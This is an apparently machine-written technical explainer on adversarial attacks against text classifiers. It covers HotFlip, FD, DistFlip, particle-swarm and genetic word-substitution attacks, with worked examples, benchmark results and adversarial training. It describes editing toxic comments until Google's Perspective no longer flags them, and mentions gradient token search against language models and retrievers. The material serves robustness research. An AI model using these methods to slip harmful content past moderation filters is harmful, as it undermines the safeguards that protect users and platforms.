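The classifier receives each token as a one-hot vector with one entry for every token in its alphabet V. The token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Let xᵢ be the vector at position i, and xᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾ its entry for token c. Flipping position i from token a to token b changes xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ from 1 to 0 and xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ from 0 to 1, so the flip is a vector v with −1 at entry a of position i, +1 at entry b, and 0 everywhere else.

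Let J(x, y) be the loss on a text x with the correct label y, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

J(x + v, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y) · v

Since v has only two entries that are not zero, the last term reduces to a difference between two entries of the gradient:

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

The attack takes the position i and the token b for which this difference is largest.

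The loss has a derivative with respect to b even at a position where b does not occur, because the classifier multiplies every entry of the one-hot vector by a weight, including the zeros. This derivative measures how the loss would change if the entry for b rose slightly above zero. One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes the derivatives for all tokens at all positions. Subtracting the current token's derivative from the replacement's estimates how much each flip would change the loss. A message of 200 characters in an alphabet of 96 has 19,000 possible single flips, and computing each loss exactly would take 19,000 forward passes.

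Most classifiers begin by turning the one-hot vector into an embedding. If E_c is the embedding of token c and eᵢ the embedding at position i, the chain rule gives ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾ = E_c · ∇J, with the gradient now taken with respect to eᵢ. The same estimate then reads

estimated change in loss = (E_b − E_a) · ∇J

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used this form to flip words in the input to translation systems. A single matrix multiplication produces all the scores and takes no more computation than the model's own output layer.

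### An example with three positions and four letters

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the text "bad" negative with probability 0.82, for a loss of 0.20. Its alphabet has four letters, and each embedding is a single number: 0 for a, 1 for b, 2 for d and 4 for t. The backward pass gives slopes of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 at the three positions. Multiplying each position's slope by each letter's embedding gives the one-hot derivatives.

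| Position | a | b | d | t |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (now b) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 (now a) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 (now d) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

Changing b to t at the first position has an estimated effect of 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. There are nine possible flips. The next table compares the four highest estimates with the change a forward pass on the new text would give.

| New text | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
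|---|---:|---:|
| tad | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| btd | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| dad | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| baa | +0.6 | +0.4 |

The estimate ranks "tad" first by a wide margin and predicts that it will lower the probability of "negative" to 0.14, but the probability doesn't change. The loss rises as the embedding moves away from b, which is why "dad" raises it somewhat, but it falls back by the time the embedding reaches t. The flip that works is "btd", which raises the loss to 1.0 and lowers the probability to 0.37. The estimate went wrong on the longest step in the first row of the alphabet, as is typical when extrapolating a curve along a straight line.

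How often this happens depends on the model. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, checked the estimate on a dense retriever, a model that finds passages by comparing vectors. The token that the gradient ranked first was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore much better for shortlisting tokens than for picking the best one. In the retrieval work that Su and colleagues build on, "HotFlip" means a different procedure, which picks a position at random, shortlists tokens by gradient and tests each with a forward pass. Gradient-guided token search later spread to attacks on language models, and *CamoDocs* (2026) still uses the same first-order estimate.

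### Insertions, deletions and chains of flips

HotFlip pads each word with blanks to a fixed length, so an insertion amounts to several flips in a row. Inserting t before the last letter of "bad" gives "batd", which changes the third position from d to t and the fourth from a blank to d. Deleting the a gives "bd", which changes the second position from a to d and the third from d to a blank. The estimated effect of an edit is the sum over all the positions that change. Longer edits would get larger scores because they change more positions, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each sum by √(2N), the length of the edit vector when it contains N flips.

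One flip is often too few, and a beam search chains them. With a beam width of β, the attack keeps β partly edited texts. At each step it runs a forward and a backward pass on every one of them, scores all their possible flips, and keeps the β best sequences. For three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃, the score is

score = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after the first change and x₂ the text after the second. The gradient is thus always fresh, but an early mistake stays in the total. "Tad" would carry its 1.8 into the next round, even though the forward pass on it would show an unchanged loss.

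With a beam of width β, HotFlip takes on the order of βr forward passes and as many backward passes to find a chain of r flips. Testing every change exactly would take βrL|V| forward passes for a text of L characters. For the 200-character message, with a beam of 10 and a limit of 20 flips, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while exact testing needs 3.8 million forward passes.

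### Results on news texts

HotFlip mainly attacked a network that combined convolutions over characters with an LSTM and classified AG News texts as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters. Each edited word had to be absent from the vocabulary, so that a flip could not turn one real word into another. In one text, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "world" with 57% confidence to "science and technology" with 95% confidence.

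Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose the wrong topic with confidence at or above a set threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and an attack that tried random character changes without gradients also did worse than HotFlip. At a threshold of 0.5, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of its edits were flips, and it deleted characters twice as often as it inserted them.

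The edits hardly affected human readers' accuracy. In a test with 600 texts, half of them edited so that the classifier misclassified them, crowd workers had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the edited ones.

The character network's word vectors may explain why it was so fragile. A word-level model maps every unknown string to the same marker, but a character model computes a vector for any string, and the vector for a misspelling can be close to that of the wrong word. One flip changed "local" to "loral", whose nearest neighbour was "moral", and "talk" to "taln", which was close to "tall" and "tale".

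### Training on the flips

Because the flips take little compute, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate flipped texts during training and add them to each batch with the original labels, a method called adversarial training. For speed, they dropped the beam search and applied the highest-scoring flips from one backward pass all at once, changing up to 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate, and tested the trained model only against flips.

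| Training | Error on clean texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With character changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real edits protected the network better than training on noise in the embedding space. It also led to about 47 fewer errors on the 7,600 clean test texts. But the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the beam search, which makes the attack at test time stronger than the one used in training.

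This kind of training assumes that the old label is still correct after the flips, which is mostly true for character edits but not for unconstrained word flips. Michel and colleagues measured the consequences in French-to-English translation, using chrF, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by comparing their character sequences with a reference. Training only on sentences with three unconstrained word flips lowered the score on clean text from 55.67 to 53.39 and made the system slightly more vulnerable to misspelled words. Training on words with swapped letters left the clean score at 55.60 and reduced the relative loss of quality under such misspellings from 23.60% to 15.72%.

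### Why free word flips change the meaning

The embedding form of the estimate shows where the trouble lies. It equals

‖E_b − E_a‖ · ‖∇J‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step from the old word to the new one. A synonym with an embedding close to the original's makes only a short step, so its score is low at almost any angle. A distant word can score highly if it lies in roughly the right direction, and in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, some unrelated word usually will. Nothing in the formula measures meaning. On a sentiment classifier, moreover, the estimate tends to favour words that really reverse the sentiment, as BAE's search does.

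In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?), the unconstrained attack replaced "pourquoi" with "construisant" (building). Limiting each flip to the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space makes the new word more likely to be related to the original, and the linear estimate works better over the shorter step. The limit also weakens the attack considerably. For a word-based LSTM translating from French, the relative loss of translation quality fell from 25.59% to 15.22%, while the chrF between the edited and original French rose only from 74.29 to 77.62.

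*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reverses the procedure to generate sentences that fall outside all of the classifier's classes, for use as training data in detecting such sentences. It replaces the most important word with a dissimilar one that, by the same gradient estimate, would raise the loss as little as possible, and keeps the sentence if the classifier still assigns the original label. The gradient works equally well for finding edits that preserve the meaning and change the label, or the reverse. The separate similarity condition determines which kind an attacker gets.

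### Word flips on film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested word-level HotFlip on a convolutional network trained on the two-class version of SST, the film-review dataset whose five-class version is SST-5. They allowed a substitution only if the new word had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the old one and the same part of speech. The attack could not replace stopwords or swap a word for another form of itself.

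With one or two flips allowed, only 41 examples survived, or 2% of the test sentences the network had classified correctly. In one, which called a film "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", the attack changed "good" to "terrific", and the network seems to have given more weight to that word than to the rest of the complaint. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of a threat to a word-level model.

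That conclusion holds for their constraints, not for gradient flips in general. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested word-level HotFlip on similar two-class film-review sentences, from Rotten Tomatoes, and describe no similarity filter for it. A single flip lowered the accuracy of an LSTM with attention from 78.8% to 30.1%, a success rate of 62%. One replacement by TextFooler, which does filter its candidates, lowered it to 49.9%. The two studies attacked different models, but the jump from 2% to 62% is hard to explain without the missing filter.

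On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, Xu and colleagues compared HotFlip and TextFooler at similar strength. HotFlip brought the same kind of network down to 75.3% accuracy with a mean sentence similarity of 0.38, while TextFooler brought it to 73.6% at 0.84. HotFlip was faster, taking 0.06 seconds per film-review sentence against TextFooler's 0.5, and 0.6 seconds against 8.0 on Yelp reviews of up to 200 words.

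The closest evidence for five grades of sentiment comes from *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which ran word-level HotFlip against a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews with five classes. The attack caused a wrong label in 71.5% of cases and changed 14.9% of the words. When the wrong label had to be at the opposite end of the scale, the attack succeeded in 24.0% of cases and changed 44.9% of the words. Most of the wrong labels in the first test therefore cannot have been reversals of sentiment.

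The TextAttack library's version of HotFlip, by Morris and colleagues, stays close to the original constraints. It changes at most two words, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and preserves part of speech, though it computes the similarity from counter-fitted vectors. A low score for this version may reflect these constraints more than any weakness in the gradient method.

### FD, the older gradient attack

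Some benchmark tables include a gradient attack labelled FD, which Wang, Liang and colleagues use as one of their baselines on SST-5 and Emotion. The attack list in THUNLP's *OpenAttack* attributes it to *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) and groups it with HotFlip and TextBugger's white-box mode as gradient-based. FD presumably stands for "forward derivative", Papernot and colleagues' term for the derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs.

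FD works on word embeddings and uses only the signs of the derivatives:

1. Select a word in the text.
2. Compute the derivative of the current class's output with respect to each coordinate of the word's embedding, and keep the signs.
3. Search the dictionary for the word that best matches these signs. Where the derivative is positive, the new word's coordinate should be lower than the old one's, and where it is negative, higher.
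4. Make the replacement, and repeat with further words until the label changes.

Suppose the signs for a word with three coordinates are +, − and +. The ideal replacement is lower in the first coordinate, higher in the second and lower in the third. The size of each difference doesn't matter, nor does how strongly the output depends on each coordinate. HotFlip's dot product takes both into account. HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the position, whereas FD's published algorithm doesn't specify how to select a word, so an implementer has to decide on the order.

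Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using a dictionary of 10,000 words. They got it to misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06, or 13%. The LSTM's accuracy was 100% on these reviews but only 78.21% on new ones. Because the attack was tested on training reviews, the result does not directly measure how it performs on texts the network has not seen.

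The method has no filter for meaning or grammar. In a review beginning "I wouldn't rent this one", it replaced "I" with "Excellent". A reader would still call the review negative but would notice the odd word at once. Papernot and colleagues left the grammar of the edited texts to future work.

### HotFlip without gradients

HotFlip runs a new search for every text and needs the gradients of the classifier it attacks. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, removed both limitations by training a second network to imitate HotFlip. They trained their own toxic-comment classifier as a surrogate and ran HotFlip against it on 13,815 toxic comments. Each flip in a successful attack became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the flip's position and new character as the target output. The resulting network, DistFlip, predicts the next flip from the text,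 without access to a classifier.

Gil and colleagues trained it on the output of several versions of HotFlip. They trained DistFlip+ on the output of HotFlip+, which uses the gradient only to discard poor flips and then measures the rest with forward passes. In the table below, the numbers in the names are beam widths, and the middle column leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeat profanities and need many flips.

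| Attack | Mean flips, all comments | Mean flips, without repeated profanities | Time per attack, relative to DistFlip+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotFlip-1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip-5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip-10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |

Gil and colleagues report a speed-up of 19 to 39 times for DistFlip over HotFlip-5 and HotFlip-10. One DistFlip flip took 12 milliseconds, so an average attack took about 0.06 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for HotFlip-10. On ordinary comments, DistFlip+ needed fewer flips than HotFlip-10, presumably because it was distilled from an attack that checked its linear estimates. On the same comments, measuring a flip's true effect instead of relying on the linear estimate saved half a flip on average, while widening the beam from 1 to 10 saved less than a tenth of a flip.

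DistFlip+ also worked against a classifier whose gradients it could not access. Gil and colleagues edited 136 toxic comments until their own surrogate no longer classified them as toxic, then submitted them to Google's Perspective, a commercial service that scores toxicity. An average of five flips per comment lowered the mean score from 0.9 to 0.67. After the edits, 42% of the comments were no longer rated toxic, though some of these moved only to "uncertain", the band between 0.3 and 0.7. In a separate check, human annotators judged 87.6% of comments edited by DistFlip-5 to be toxic, against 89.8% of unedited toxic comments.

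## Searching combinations of replacements with a particle swarm

Because a greedy attack never revisits a choice, it can miss two replacements that flip the label only in combination. Suppose that just two words in "it's a charming and often affecting journey" have candidates, and that a classifier gives the edited sentences these invented positive probabilities:

| | "affecting" kept | "moving" | "stirring" |
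|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "charming" kept | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| "pleasant" | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| "quaint" | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The greedy recipe starts with "charming", the more important word, and picks "pleasant", which lowers the probability to 0.62. It then adds "moving" and reaches 0.55. No words remain, so the attack fails, although "quaint" and "stirring" together would have flipped the label. "Quaint" does almost nothing alone, so the attack discards it at the first step. A beam search of width 2 would have found the pair, because it would have kept "stirring" alongside "pleasant".

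*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* similarly argues that fixed importance orders are imprecise and limit the combinations an attack can try. Its search replaces or restores one randomly chosen word at each step, so it can undo a bad early choice. A particle swarm instead keeps many edited sentences at once and copies words from the better ones into the others.

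### The swarm in continuous space

Eberhart and Kennedy introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995, with flocks of birds as their model. Each particle is a point that moves through a space in search of the position with the highest score. It has a velocity, and the algorithm records the best position that the particle has reached and the best that any particle has reached. At every step, it updates each coordinate d of each particle:

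v_d ← ωv_d + c₁r₁(p_d − x_d) + c₂r₂(g_d − x_d)

x_d ← x_d + v_d

Here x_d is the particle's position, v_d its velocity, p_d its own best position and g_d the swarm's best. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity is kept. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the particle is pulled toward the two best positions, and the random numbers r₁ and r₂ vary those pulls from step to step.

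Suppose a particle is at position 2 with velocity 1. Its own best position is 3, and the swarm's best is 6. If ω, r₁ and r₂ are all 0.5 and both constants are 1, the new velocity is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3, and the particle moves to 5. If it had moved past the swarm's best, the last term would have become negative and pulled it back.

### Sentences as particles

Words can't be added or subtracted in this way. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) therefore adapts a binary version of the algorithm that Kennedy and Eberhart published in 1997. A particle's position is a whole edited sentence, and each coordinate is either the original word or one of its candidate replacements. The score is the probability that the victim model assigns to the target label, which for a positive review is "negative".

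Velocity becomes a tendency to change a word. Its update is

v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

where I(a, b) is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The sigmoid function, σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), turns the velocity into a probability between 0 and 1. The attack runs as follows:

1. Make N copies of the original sentence and replace one random word in each. Give every word in every copy a random velocity between −1 and 1.
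2. Query the victim on each particle, and record each particle's own best and the swarm's best.
3. Stop if the victim assigns the target label to any particle, or if the iteration limit T has passed.
4. Update the velocities.
5. With probability P_i, move the particle towards its own best. If it moves, each of its words changes to the word in that best text with probability σ(v_d).
6. With probability P_g, move it towards the swarm's best in the same way.
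7. With probability P_m, mutate the particle by replacing one more word. Return to step 2.

Zang and colleagues used 60 particles and at most 20 iterations. With their settings, the quantities at iteration t are

ω = 0.2 + 0.6(T − t)/T

P_i = 0.8 − 0.6t/T

P_g = 0.2 + 0.6t/T

P_m = max(0, 1 − 2E/D)

where E is the number of changed words and D the length of the text. The inertia weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. Early on, particles mostly return to their own best texts, and later they gather around the swarm's best. Mutation becomes rarer as a text accumulates changes, and stops once half its words are new.

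The published velocity formula oddly makes a particle move slowest where it differs most from the best texts. If a particle's word differs from the word in both best texts, the bracket in the formula equals −2 and the velocity falls, so the particle becomes less likely to take the better word. If its word matches both, the velocity rises, but copying an identical word has no effect.

TextAttack's version of the search gives I the opposite sign, but it also begins each move with the best text and copies the particle's words into it, so the two reversals cancel out. A user noticed the second reversal and asked on the code's GitHub page whether the two texts were in the right order. TextAttack does allow larger velocities, up to 3 in either direction, which puts the chance of a change between 0.047 and 0.953. Velocities between −1 and 1 would keep it between 0.27 and 0.73.

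### One generation by hand

Three particles are enough to find the missing pair in the "charming journey" example. To keep the arithmetic short, all velocities start at zero, ω and P_i are 0.8, and P_g is 0.2. Each score is the probability of the negative label, so an attack succeeds when its score exceeds 0.50.

| Particle | First text | Score | After the moves | After mutation | New score |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---:|
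| A | pleasant, affecting | 0.38 | pleasant, affecting | pleasant, affecting | 0.38 |
| B | quaint, affecting | 0.15 | quaint, affecting | quaint, stirring | 0.59 |
| C | charming, stirring | 0.24 | pleasant, stirring | pleasant, stirring | 0.42 |

After one round of scoring, A is the swarm's best. Each particle is still at its own best position, so step 5 changes nothing. Suppose only C draws a move in step 6. Both of C's words match its own best and differ from the swarm's best, so the two terms in the bracket cancel and the velocity stays at zero. Each word therefore changes with probability 0.5. C happens to take "pleasant" from A and keep "stirring".

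The next step is mutation. A and B have each changed one word in seven, so each mutates with probability 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. C has changed two, so its probability is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. Suppose only B mutates and it draws "stirring", which flips the label.

The attack has made seven queries: one on the original, three on the first texts and three on the new ones. A greedy attack would have used eight just to rank the words. The draws were lucky, though, and with real candidate lists a random mutation seldom picks the right word.

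To mutate a text, TextAttack scores every candidate for every word, keeps the best candidate for each word and then picks one of these at random, with larger gains more likely to be picked. It could still find the pair here, because "stirring" is the best replacement for "affecting", and "quaint" is the best replacement for "charming" once "stirring" is in place. It would miss a pair if neither word were ever the best choice at its position.

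This kind of mutation takes many queries. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the swarm needs on the order of N × T × W × K queries for N particles, T iterations and W words with up to K candidates each. With 60 particles, 20 iterations and four replaceable words that have eleven candidates each, this comes to 52,800 queries. The greedy recipe needs at most 52 for the same sentence. The swarm uses far fewer than its limit if it succeeds early, but it can use a large part of it if it fails.

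### Candidates from HowNet

The swarm works with any list of candidate replacements. Zang and colleagues paired it with a new list based on sememes, the smallest units of word meaning. The HowNet dictionary describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, and it labels each sense of a word separately.

One word can replace another if the two have senses with exactly the same sememes. A complete set of sememes is meant to describe a meaning in full, so two senses with identical sets should mean the same thing. Words that share only some sememes are related, but they may be antonyms. Zang and colleagues replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and the replacement must be the same part of speech as the original. They look up the dictionary form of each word and restore the ending afterwards, so a plural noun gets a plural replacement.

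This rule produces many more candidates than the older sources. On SST-2, a two-class film-review dataset, it produced an average of 10.97 candidates per word, compared with 3.08 from WordNet and 3.27 from counter-fitted vectors filtered by a language model. For a sentence in which a woman "breaks the pie dish", WordNet had no synonym for "pie", while HowNet gave more than 60 replacements, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese" and "ham".

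The example of ham and pie shows how coarse the descriptions are. The dictionary has about 2,000 labels for over 100,000 words, so many words have the same description merely because they belong to the same category. This may do little harm in a film review, where the sentiment seldom depends on the food. Other replacements match the dictionary description but make no sense in context. For example, one swarm attack changed a report that a company "may be up for sale" to "may be up for monopoly".

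*LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), an improved version of the swarm, returns to WordNet on the grounds that HowNet offers too few candidates for a diverse population. Zang and colleagues, however, counted more than three times as many candidates from HowNet as from WordNet. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) keeps the discrete swarm but links words to replacements through chains of associations. Its score also favours short chains, so the search takes some account of how far the replacements are from the original words.

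### The genetic attack

The swarm was not the first attack to keep a population of texts. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new texts from pairs of old ones. Its basic operation, called Perturb, edits one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours among counter-fitted vectors.
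2. Take its eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, and keep the four that a language model finds most likely in the context.
3. Insert the one that most raises the target label's probability.

The attack starts with 60 texts that each contain one such edit. To build the next generation, it keeps the best text unchanged and draws pairs of parents at random, favoring texts with high scores. Each child takes every word from one parent or the other at random and then goes through Perturb once. The attack stops when a text gets the target label or after 20 generations. Zang and colleagues copied the population size and the generation limit for the swarm.

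Both methods combine words from different edited sentences. A child in the genetic attack takes words from two current texts, while a particle moves towards the best texts recorded so far, including its own best. The genetic attack uses fewer queries per generation because Perturb tests candidates for only one word.

Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack had a 97% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB reviews cut to 100 words, and changed 14.7% of the words. Applying Perturb greedily, without a population, had a 52% success rate and changed 19%. On SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, the genetic attack had a 70% success rate. The sentences it edited there averaged nine words, so the 25% limit on changed words allowed only about two edits. Successful attacks took an average of 43.5 seconds on IMDB and 5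 seconds on SNLI.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) describes GAversary, which builds on the genetic attack. It also evolves 60 texts and stops after 20 generations, because longer runs brought no improvement. In its best case, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% (a 92% success rate), while BAE cut it to 27.6% (64%). But GAversary has no limit on similarity or part of speech, and it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, so part of its lead may come from looser rules.

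### The swarm's published results

Zang and colleagues tested their full attack, Sememe+PSO, on IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI against two victim models: BERT and a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions. For each dataset they drew 1,000 texts of 10 to 100 words that the victim classified correctly, and they rejected any result that changed more than 25% of the words. The table compares the attack's success rates, in per cent, with those of the genetic attack and PWWS, the greedy attack that uses WordNet synonyms.

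| Victim | Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BiLSTM | Sememe+PSO | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 |
| BiLSTM | Genetic attack | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 |
| BiLSTM | PWWS | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 |
| BERT | Sememe+PSO | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| BERT | Genetic attack | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| BERT | PWWS | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |

These rates were very high for 2019, especially on the short sentences of SST-2, where an attacker has few words to work with. The swarm changed fewer words than the genetic attack on all three datasets. Against BERT, it changed 3.7% of words on IMDB and 8.2% on SST-2, while the genetic attack changed 7.4% and 10.4%. PWWS was close to the swarm on SST-2, changing 8.5%.

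The three attacks differ in their candidate replacements as well as their search methods, and Sememe+PSO had by far the longest candidate lists. Zang and colleagues therefore also ran each search method with each source of candidates. They also varied the population size and the iteration limit, and the swarm beat the genetic search at every setting, most clearly when both were low. However, an iteration of the swarm can use many more queries than an iteration of the genetic search, so the same iteration limit doesn't give both methods the same query limit.

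### Transfer and adversarial training

Zang and colleagues tested whether the edited texts also fool a model that the attacker never queried. They ran BERT on the texts made to attack the BiLSTM, and the BiLSTM on the texts made to attack BERT. Lower accuracy on these texts means the attack transfers better.

| Direction | Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BiLSTM to BERT | Sememe+PSO | 75.8 | 64.7 | 59.5 |
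| BiLSTM to BERT | Genetic attack | 81.9 | 70.6 | 61.3 |
| BiLSTM to BERT | PWWS | 77.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| BERT to BiLSTM | Sememe+PSO | 78.4 | 58.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT to BiLSTM | Genetic attack | 86.6 | 65.7 | 49.7 |
| BERT to BiLSTM | PWWS | 81.6 | 58.7 | 45.2 |

The swarm's texts transferred best in five of the six cases, though on SST-2 their lead over PWWS was less than a point. Transfer was weak overall on IMDB, where BERT still classified about three-quarters of the swarm's texts correctly. The attack may not have caused all of BERT's errors, since BERT misclassifies about 9% of IMDB reviews even without an attack.

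For adversarial training, Zang and colleagues made 692 adversarial examples from SST-2's training sentences and added them to the training set, increasing its size by a tenth. They then retrained the BiLSTM and attacked it again. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate for each kind of added example. The last column uses only swarm examples that were manually confirmed to keep their original label.

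| Attack | Rate before | Genetic examples | PWWS examples | Swarm examples | Swarm, checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Genetic attack | 67.7 | −2.6 | −0.6 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| PWWS | 73.3 | −2.7 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.5 |
| Sememe+PSO | 93.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 | −2.9 | −4.3 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that training on the swarm's examples protects a classifier better than training on other attacks' examples, even against those other attacks. Their results support this for the genetic attack, but PWWS's own examples protected slightly better against PWWS. All the effects are small. A change of three points is about 30 texts in 1,000, and the swarm still succeeded against roughly nine sentences in ten after every kind of training.

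The checked examples gave the clearest benefit. This makes sense, because adversarial training assumes that the original labels still apply.

Alzantot and colleagues had found no benefit from adding 1,000 adversarial examples, generated by a genetic algorithm, to IMDB's 25,000 training reviews. The retrained classifier labelled almost all the added examples correctly, but new attacks on the test set worked as well as before. The added examples made up a smaller share of the training data than in the SST-2 experiment (4% against 9%), but the modest gains on SST-2 suggest that a larger share would not have changed the result much.

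### Running times

Later measurements differ on how the swarm's speed compares with the genetic attack's. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) timed both attacks against BERT in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, and Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) did the same in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box*. The Yelp figures below come from their totals of 72 and 10 hours for 500 reviews.

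| Dataset | Measured by | Swarm, seconds per text | Genetic, seconds per text |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | Zhao and colleagues | 14.4 | 43.2 |
| MR | Zhao and colleagues | 25.2 | 133.9 |
| IMDB | Zhao and colleagues | 1,495 | 2,477 |
| Yelp | Maheshwary and colleagues | 518 | 72 |

Differences in the candidate replacements may explain the reversal. Maheshwary and colleagues gave both searches the same WordNet synonyms, and the swarm was seven times slower. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the genetic attack succeeded on 68.3% of MR sentences, against 93.8% for the swarm, so more of the genetic attack's runs would have continued to the last generation.

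Long texts take the most time and queries. At 1,495 seconds per review, attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews one after another would take 17 days. TextFooler needed about 18 seconds per Yelp review in Maheshwary and colleagues' test. With HowNet candidates, the swarm made an average of 81,351 queries per IMDB review and succeeded on 99.0%. Maheshwary and colleagues' own greedy attack used the same candidates, made 737 queries and succeeded on 97.4%. The swarm needs far fewer queries on short sentences. Yoo and colleagues counted an average of 2,039 on MR, compared with 62,346 on Yelp.

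### How many words the swarm changes

The swarm's perturbation rate varies as widely as its speed. The figures in the next table are all for attacks on BERT. Poem Sentiment is a dataset of lines of verse, averaging eight words each, in four classes.

| Dataset | Measured by | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | Zang and colleagues | 91.2% | 8.2% |
| SST-2 | Zhao and colleagues | 90.9% | 19.8% |
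| MR | Zhao and colleagues | 93.8% | 20.3% |
| IMDB | Zang and colleagues | 98.7% | 3.7% |
| IMDB | Maheshwary and colleagues | 99.0% | 4.5% |
| IMDB | Xiao and colleagues | 91.3% | 17.4% |
| Yelp | Maheshwary and colleagues | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| Poem Sentiment | Xiao and colleagues | 65.8% | 19.6% |

On SST-2 the success rates are nearly equal, but Zhao and colleagues' swarm changed more than three words per sentence on average, while Zang and colleagues' original changed between one and two. Xiao and colleagues ran the swarm in TextAttack, where the standard recipe protects stopwords and forbids changing a word twice, but has no similarity filter and no 25% limit. Maheshwary and colleagues applied a similarity filter with a minimum of 0.84, and their success rate on IMDB is close to the original. A benchmark that uses the TextAttack recipe may therefore show much heavier edits than the original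 attack would have made.

Zhao and colleagues reduced time and edits by narrowing the search. Their attack, TAMPERS, first uses a greedy search to find a small set of words that is enough to flip the label when replaced. It then restores these words one at a time, each time running a genetic search over the rest to see whether the label can still flip. On MR, it changed 8.3% of the words in 10.6 seconds per text, with a success rate of 89.7%. On IMDB, it took 98 seconds per review.

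LEAP still searches over the whole sentence but changes how the particles move. Xiao and colleagues argue that the swarm gets stuck late in the search when the inertia weight decreases linearly, so they set each particle's weight according to its score. They also draw starting velocities from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values, and replace random mutation with the single best edit available. Against BERT, LEAP succeeded on 71.4% of the Poem Sentiment lines and changed 16.1% of the words. On AG News, it cut the time per successful attack from 178 seconds to 70.

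TextAttack now also includes LEAP. In TextAttack's version, the probabilities of changing each word add up to 1 across the sentence. Each move starts from the best text, so on average it copies in only about one of the particle's own words, however long the sentence is. The particle therefore becomes almost a copy of the best text.

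## Editing characters: TextBugger and DeepWordBug

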